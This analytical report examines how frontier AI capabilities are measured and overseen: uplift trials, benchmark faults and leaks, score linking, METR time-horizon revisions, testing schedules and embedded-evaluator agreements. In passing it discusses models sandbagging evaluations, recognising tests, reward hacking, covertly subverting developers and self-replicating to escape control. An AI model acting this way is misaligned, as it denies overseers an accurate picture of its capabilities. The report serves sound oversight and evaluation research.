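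Suppose, for illustration, that AI halves the time for 50 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 50, saving 25 per cent overall. If developers withhold 40 of the tasks on which AI would help, the trial covers the remaining 10 and the 50 others, and the measured saving would be about 8 per cent. Randomisation cannot correct this, because it happens after the developers have chosen which tasks to submit.

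Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone spends two hours supervising three tasks, the records may show two hours for each, or six in total. A future trial could randomise whole working days or teams and measure all the work completed. That would account for parallel work but require many more participants, and people who depend on AI might still refuse to join.

### Letting experts judge the research

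Speed is weak evidence of whether AI can do the research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access, but could not see the paper. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

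The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers and then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither spent even half of its budget for model use.

The set-up was not an obvious case of weak elicitation. Kirgis and colleagues chose Opus 4.8 after trial runs with models from two companies. They also repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and got similar results.

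The researchers who wrote the original papers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with some of them.

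Blind review would remove the authors' bias, but it is an unreliable measure. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

These results do not contradict the R&D Automation Index, because the index also counts work that people direct and supervise. But they show why the share of work that AI leads depends on how one divides the work. If a project has ten engineering tasks and one decision about which hypothesis to pursue, and agents lead all the engineering while a person makes the decision, AI leads 91 per cent of the tasks. Yet the project's success may depend on that one decision. An index should therefore report research judgement separately from engineering.

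### When the reference is wrong

Calibration assumes that the reference measurement is more accurate than the figure being checked, or at least that its errors are known. Outside evaluators often have less time than the developer and know the model less well, so their scores may be too low. hugobowne notes that in pre-release tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model did not complete an unpublished machine-learning task, partly because time was short, and that the results were a lower bound. The task may also have suited AI because it was unusually easy to check, in which case the results would overstate the model's general research ability.

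If an evaluator finds 54 per cent with weak elicitation and the developer reports 62 per cent, lowering the developer's figure would make it less accurate. Before anyone changes a series of results, each team should try the other's set-up. The higher score is then the better estimate of what the model can do, provided the model did not cheat and the team did not tune its prompts on the scored tasks.

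Human baselines can also mislead, because evaluators can afford to time only a few people on each long task. If those people were unfamiliar with the work and took twice as long as a normal expert, the model's estimated time horizon would double.

Long tasks are also scarce. METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an upper bound of more than 20 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR attributed the high upper bound to limited test data. A developer's figure of 15 hours would have been about three times METR's estimate, but it would not have clearly conflicted with it because it would have fallen below the upper bound.

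METR warns that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and it has improved the automated monitors it uses to detect this. If a model holds back by a similar amount in the developer's test and the evaluator's, the two scores will match and E_n will be close to zero, even though both scores understate the model's capability.

### What a real-world reference costs

Benchmarks can also differ from real use in ways that a better harness would not fix. For example, models outscore experts on written tests of laboratory biology, but a novice who wants to grow a virus also needs practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could supply that skill.

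Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to leading AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked their answers, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

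The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so on this measure alone, AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Partial results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, and the AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The estimate suggests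 a modest benefit and makes a very large average benefit unlikely for the models of the time.

The trial had too few participants for such a difficult task. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. All of them greatly overestimated how many people would succeed. A similar trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

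Even the smaller trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, of which participants attended 37 on average. Their paid participation totaled more than 22,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work. The trial also required staff, materials and a secure laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum was among the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design.

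The results also took time. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper is dated February 2026, so its models were at least six months old by publication. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill with AI keep changing.

A regime could not repeat such a trial for every checkpoint, but it could run one every year or two and give the same models cheaper tests at the same time, such as written troubleshooting questions and short practical exercises. If these tests predicted the trial's results across several generations of models, evaluators could rely on them between trials. One trial cannot establish that they do, and an interval as wide as 0.74 to 2.62 would leave even a good test poorly calibrated.

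## Keeping results comparable as tests and models change

Calibration can make two results for the same checkpoint comparable. Comparing this year's models with last year's is harder because evaluators have to change the tests as models improve. Results in a series can stop being comparable because models reach the test's maximum score, test tasks leak into their training data, or some tasks turn out to be faulty.

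### Saturated, faulty and leaked tests

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That score corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems, so even a much stronger model could solve only one more. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Tier 4 took fourteen months.

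The test also had faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two that Epoch found in January 2026. One was only in the grading, so Epoch re-graded the models' old answers. The other was in a problem statement, so Epoch had to re-run every model that had scored more than 10 per cent. By May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

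The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If models could not have passed any of those 19, a perfect model would have scored only 62 per cent on the old set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that when Epoch re-tested a selection of notable models, their scores rose but their rankings stayed broadly similar.

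The same test can suffer from both faults and leaks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real bug in open-source software and then pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description left out.

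The flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84 per cent. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and this slowdown may have been due more to the tasks than to the models.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release notes. A model that has memorized the answer can pass such a task even though a good programmer could fail it. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks,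 but it does not show how many points this added to each model's score.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a human reviewer judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

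If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10 per cent of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain many of these passes, because the engineers found that 9.4 per cent of all tasks had tests that might accept an incomplete fix. Strict tests lower scores and lenient ones raise them, so evaluators cannot correct old results by adding a fixed number of points to each.

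### Putting two versions on one scale

Once evaluators replace tasks, they need a way to compare the old scores with the new ones. Statisticians call this linking. Exam boards use it because their questions change from year to year. A common model gives the chance that a test-taker succeeds at a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. METR's time horizon curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of the horizon as θ and the logarithm of the human working time as b. METR measures difficulty by timing people or estimating how long they would take, whereas exam boards usually estimate it from the test results.

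The formula also shows how much information a saturated test loses. The information a task provides about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when a model succeeds half the time and about 0.023 when it succeeds 97.6 per cent of the time. Evaluators would need more than ten times as many of the easier tasks to measure ability equally precisely.

Only the difference between θ and b affects the result, so the scale has no natural zero. If evaluators analyse two versions of a test separately, the two scales may have different zero points. To align the scales, evaluators keep some tasks, called anchors, in both versions.

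Suppose the anchor tasks have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the old scale and 0.9 on the new one. The tasks are the same, so if discrimination is equal, adding 0.3 to a value on the new scale converts it to the old one. A model that scores 2.0 on the new scale would score 2.3 on the old one. On both scales, it is 1.1 above the average anchor difficulty, which means a 75 per cent chance of success on a task of that difficulty if discrimination (a) is 1. Without the conversion, someone comparing this model's 2.0 with an older model's 2.1 would see a decline, although ability rose by 0.2.

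If discrimination differs, the units of the two scales differ as well. Suppose the anchors' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.0 on the old scale and 0.8 on the new. Evaluators would then multiply the new values by 1.25 and add 0.075 to make the averages match. This would put the model at about 2.6 instead of 2.3.

If the anchors leak between rounds, newer models will do better on them, and the anchors' estimated difficulty will fall. A fall from 1.2 to 0.9 for this reason would wrongly add 0.3 to every new model's result. Evaluators can look for single anchors that have become much easier than the rest, but this check fails if all the anchors leak together. Running an old checkpoint on both test versions provides a separate link between them, because a model whose training ended before the new tasks existed cannot have learned them.

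### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how Epoch combines them, and Epoch AI says the index now covers 41. A statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. AI models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. For example, if one model scores 90 per cent on an easy benchmark and 20 per cent on a hard one, a second model that scores 50 per cent on the hard one ranks higher, even if it never took the easy one.

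Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores have meaning. A gain of 10 points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The method uses no information about release dates or computing power, yet the estimated capabilities rise roughly in a straight line over time. An upward bend in that line can therefore be evidence that progress has sped up, and METR used Anthropic's version of the index in this way.

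Faults in the component benchmarks carry over into the index. Epoch's data have included results from the February 2025 version of FrontierMath, so the corrected version should enter as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty. The index also reduces many skills to one number, so a model's score could rise because it has improved at mathematics, while its ability to attack networks stays the same. The index is therefore better for tracking general progress, and perhaps for deciding when to test a model thoroughly, than for deciding whether it has reached a cyber threshold.

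### What METR's revisions did to its figures

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the tasks behind its time horizons with a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly because some were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new version changed the published horizons considerably, although the models were the same.

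| Model | Original tasks, minutes (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
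| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

On the new tasks, older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time measured from 2023 onward fell from 165 to 131 days, and the one measured from 2024 onward fell from 109 to 89 days. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 54-fold on the original tasks and 91-fold on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A joint regime could avoid some of this difference by agreeing on such a rule before anyone writes new tasks.

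METR had also changed the software framework it used to run the tests, so it ran the original tasks in both frameworks to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's result fell from 289 minutes to 270 with the new software, then rose to 320 with the new tasks as well. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain both changes, but METR concluded from several such comparisons that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes.

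METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. To calculate a trend since 2019, it had to combine old values for three early models with new values for the rest. To link its rounds this way, a regime would need developers to keep old checkpoints available for testing.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50 per cent, so the mistake lengthened its time horizon. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published 4 hours and 49 minutes, then 5 hours and 20 minutes, and its data now give about 4.9 hours. The two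 revisions largely cancelled out, which is the only reason the latest figure is close to the original.

METR's time horizon estimates for the strongest models remain sensitive to how it analyses the data. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 to 9 hours, even though it would have performed better. This is because its occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length, so the curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length.

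The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. About a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. Roughly correcting for these errors would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25 to 40 per cent.

METR (2026) says that its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the last. But a revision that moves the estimates for old and new models in opposite directions can change the estimated doubling time, which matters for deciding how often to test. METR published both sets of values and the underlying data, so others can trace the effects of each revision.

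### How often to test

A testing schedule can start from how much growth the parties are willing to leave unmeasured. If a time horizon doubles every T days and the next round takes place I days after the last, the horizon grows between rounds by a factor of

2^(I/T)

With a doubling time of four months, six months between rounds allows about 2.8-fold growth. With METR's estimate of 89 days, it allows about 4.1-fold growth. If the parties permit growth by a factor of k at most, the longest interval is

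I = T · log₂(k)

For k = 2, this is the doubling time. For k = 1.5, it is about 71 days if the doubling time is four months and 52 days if the doubling time is 89 days.

These intervals assume that results are available immediately. If a round takes d days to produce a report, people rely on the previous result for I + d days, so the longest interval becomes T · log₂(k) − d. METR's pilot across four companies took nine weeks from the end of the assessment period to publication. With k = 2 and a four-month doubling time, that delay would shorten the interval from about 122 days to 59. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one to two weeks as the minimum for measuring one model's horizon, and a two-week delay would shorten the interval to 108 days. Faster reporting can therefore let the parties run rounds less often.

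The formula can also be used to estimate how long a test will remain useful. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, only five of which take people that long. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, a factor of 3.3 below this limit. If horizons double every four months, models would reach the limit in almost seven months. Starting from 10.4 hours, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5, they would reach it in only two and a half. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which came out about five months after Opus 4.5, reached an estimated 17.4 hours. Evaluators should plan from the upper end, because they need time to write harder tasks before results from the old ones become unreliable. They should also schedule tests for capability thresholds sooner when the last result is less certain.

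### What should trigger a test

A calendar trigger is the easiest to plan for. Anthropic uses one for its risk reports, which are due every three to six months. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. A six-month interval may be short enough when a risk is far from its threshold, but it is hard to justify when the risk is only one doubling away.

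Real progress also comes in jumps. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differ by a factor of about 2.4, although Anthropic released the models only three months apart. The intervals are wide, but a jump of that size between scheduled rounds could move a model past a threshold.

Testing at each release catches such jumps in public models but not in internal ones, and it ties the evaluators' workload to the developers' launch dates. METR mostly times its public measurements to releases but cannot keep up with all of them. In September 2026 its list still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

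A capability trigger starts a new test when a model improves by more than an agreed amount. METR came close to this when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. It had already found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from agents copying themselves and escaping control. METR extended that finding to the new model because the model's time horizon was in line with the trend and there were no risk-critical changes in its architecture, training incentives or access. METR's conclusion about future models was conditional on trends holding, so a model that beat the trend or worked differently would need a new assessment.

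The weakness of this approach is measurement error. METR estimated the model's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A model could be well above the trend without the test clearly showing it.

A joint regime could combine the triggers by setting a maximum interval between rounds and requiring a test before each major release and an extra test after any large improvement. Developers could detect such improvements by running a short set of benchmarks on each major internal checkpoint. If they used the Epoch index and its original relationship to time horizons still held, a gain of 5 points would indicate that the time horizon had roughly doubled. Independent evaluators would have to check that relationship regularly. They would also have to check the developers' scores, since a developer could otherwise postpone a full test by under-reporting progress.

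### Keeping tasks secret and replacing them

Held-out tasks, which evaluators keep from developers, are the main protection against leaks. After its two audits, OpenAI recommended more privately written tests. But fewer people can find mistakes in secret tasks. Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems, and the set contained many errors. Evaluators therefore need outside specialists who can inspect the tasks without passing them to developers.

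Who can see the tasks also matters. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, so its rivals do not compete with it on equal terms, even if OpenAI never trains on those problems. Testing can also expose tasks, because the model may run on someone else's computers. When METR tests an openly available model, it looks for a hosting company that will not keep the data.

Evaluators can limit the damage from leaks by replacing some of the tasks each round. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and evaluators replace the oldest 50 each time. Consecutive rounds share 150 tasks that can serve as anchors, but rounds four apart share none, so evaluators have to link them through the rounds between. If each link has an independent error of 0.1 on the ability scale, the four links have a combined error of 0.1 × √4, or 0.2. A small set of anchors used only once a year would provide a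 direct link and expose those tasks less often.

Developers can also optimise for a known test without seeing any of its tasks, by training on similar ones. Some of the gain will be real ability, but the score may exaggerate how well the model does other work. To estimate by how much, evaluators could write new tasks on which older models score the same as on the existing ones. If a newer model then scores 80 per cent on the existing tasks and 65 per cent on the new ones, about 15 points of its score are specific to the known test. METR also warns that AI systems typically recognise when someone is testing them and may then behave differently.

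METR made a simpler comparison by leaving out the roughly 15 per cent of its tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model is also unusually good at this kind of task, so METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. New tasks of the same kind and similar length, unknown to developers, would test that explanation better.

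## Access to models and staff, and the right to publish

METR had little evidence beyond Anthropic's assurance that Claude Opus 4.6 had not trained on the public tasks it did so well on. With access to the training records, METR could have searched for those tasks itself. An evaluator's conclusions depend on what the developer lets it see, and readers learn of them only as far as the developer lets it publish.

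### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator who uses only the public product can learn what an ordinary customer could do with it, but most other conclusions require access or information from inside the company.

| Resource | Conclusion it supports | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A named checkpoint with safeguards off | What the model can do | Refusals look like inability |
| Several checkpoints from one training run | When an ability appeared; whether the developer's own series is accurate | One matching result passes for proof of the whole series |
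| Raw reasoning traces | Whether the model succeeded by permitted means, and whether it suspected a test | Cheating or holding back goes unnoticed |
| Permission to train the model further | How much more ability others could bring out | A model that withholds an ability looks weak |
| Training data and rewards | Whether the model has seen the test tasks; whether training encouraged bad behaviour | The evaluator has to take the developer's word |
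| Records of internal use and monitoring | How often models misbehave in real work, and whether the company notices | Behaviour in tests has to stand in for behaviour at work |
| Computing power and time | That a low score reflects the model | A low score may reflect too little effort |
| Staff interviews and internal documents | How the company uses its models, and where its evidence is thin | The evaluator does not know what to ask for |

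Evaluators need more access to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. One honest success proves the ability exists, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough. METR (2024) points out that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve, even if nobody can steal the model and train it further. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do if evaluators can try to bring out the ability themselves.

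In January 2026, researchers proposed three levels of access for evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. At the first level, evaluators receive minimal information about the model and "black-box" access, which lets them send it prompts and read its answers. The researchers think this might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. At the second level, evaluators receive substantial information and "grey-box" access, which reveals part of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At the third, they receive comprehensive information and "white-box" access to the model's internal workings. The researchers believe these levels match what the Code means by "appropriate" access.

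Each level combines access to the model with access to information, but developers can grant one without the other. An evaluator could examine a model's internal workings without knowing anything about how the company uses it, or could interview staff for weeks but only query the model from outside. The report on each round should therefore state the level of model access and the level of information separately.

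### From Amodei's essay to the agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI, with evaluators inside the companies as the first step. He said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The same day, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, which soon added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

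Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic said the description of it seeking strict editorial control did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

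Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. Third-tier evaluators also get access close to an employee's.

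METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with these six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. SecureBio is in the first tier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that newer partners start with fewer rights while Anthropic checks whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

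Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits even to METR. Withholding architectural information could matter, since METR used it in its four-company exercise to judge how well companies could monitor their models' reasoning. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its rivals. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, but only after internal approval. The company therefore decides when an evaluator's question is important enough.

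OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog thezvi. Apollo Research will assess four claims about "subversion" (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions): that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

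For this work, Apollo can examine relevant code, datasets and training results, and query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

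Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule guards against publishing mistakes and gossip, but a true warning may stay out of the report if no document supports it and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will be able to read raw reasoning from a handful of models, at least one internal-only, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more access during the pilot. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this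 affected its conclusions. Other evaluators should do the same so that readers can see what limits the developer set.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can sample checkpoints and set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

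| Arrangement | Scope and duration | Contact with staff | Redactions and veto | Conflict rules and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; six people; duration not announced | Broad, with Anthropic's encouragement | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Separate team within METR; no payment |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | At Anthropic's discretion | Anthropic must approve publication | Payment not announced |
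| Accenture and its AI business Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, simulated attacks, alignment and safeguards | Not announced | More limited rights than METR's | Anthropic pays for the first phase |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion; six people for four months | Approved staff only; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions; conditions on using staff statements | Payment not announced |
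| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment evaluations; six weeks from early December | Approved researchers | Editorial control, but redactions and no published results on internal-only models | No payment; OpenAI supplies computing power and screens staff for conflicts |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run, then monitoring; duration not announced | Not announced | OpenAI redacts confidential information | No payment |
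| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training; duration not announced | Works for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Not announced |

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) In its proposal, METR said that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

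Limits on staff contact have drawn the sharpest criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is likely to deter employees who want to report a problem discreetly, and they may know best what the tests have missed.

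Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He and two other dismissed safety employees had already said they feared this.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims.

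The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. But the reply does not explain why OpenAI's evaluators received less than METR had received at Anthropic a month earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks well of the evaluators, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the voluntary White House Accord without mentioning the earlier, stronger pledge. The critics are right that the published terms fall short of that pledge. The next round of agreements will show whether OpenAI has abandoned it or only postponed it.

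### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Six days after Amodei's essay, evaluators and researchers set out what they would consider credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. They have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
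- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
- Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance through lawsuits, and evaluators can count on their funding even after such findings.
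- Evaluators have access equivalent to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Three of the conditions clearly separate the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Independence and editorial control | Transparency | Access like a senior employee's |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Mostly met | Mostly met, though no time limit on redactions is public | Nearly met; architecture is off limits |
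| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not met, because Anthropic approves publication | Not met | Not met |
| Accenture and Faculty at Anthropic | Not met, because of their business with Anthropic | Not met so far | Not met so far |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Partly met; payment terms are not public | Partly met; staff statements need confirmation | Not met |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Mostly met, though OpenAI approves its staff | Partly met; the board committee sees everything, the public does not | Not met |
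| METR at OpenAI | Probably met in part; editorial terms are not public | Unclear | Not met |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Doubtful | Unclear | Unclear; "deep access" is undefined |

Goodfire's independence is doubtful because its findings mainly serve the company it is assessing. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but it is still awkward to assess a possible buyer. In Accenture's case, Clubic reports that the partners each plan to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep the relationship friendly.

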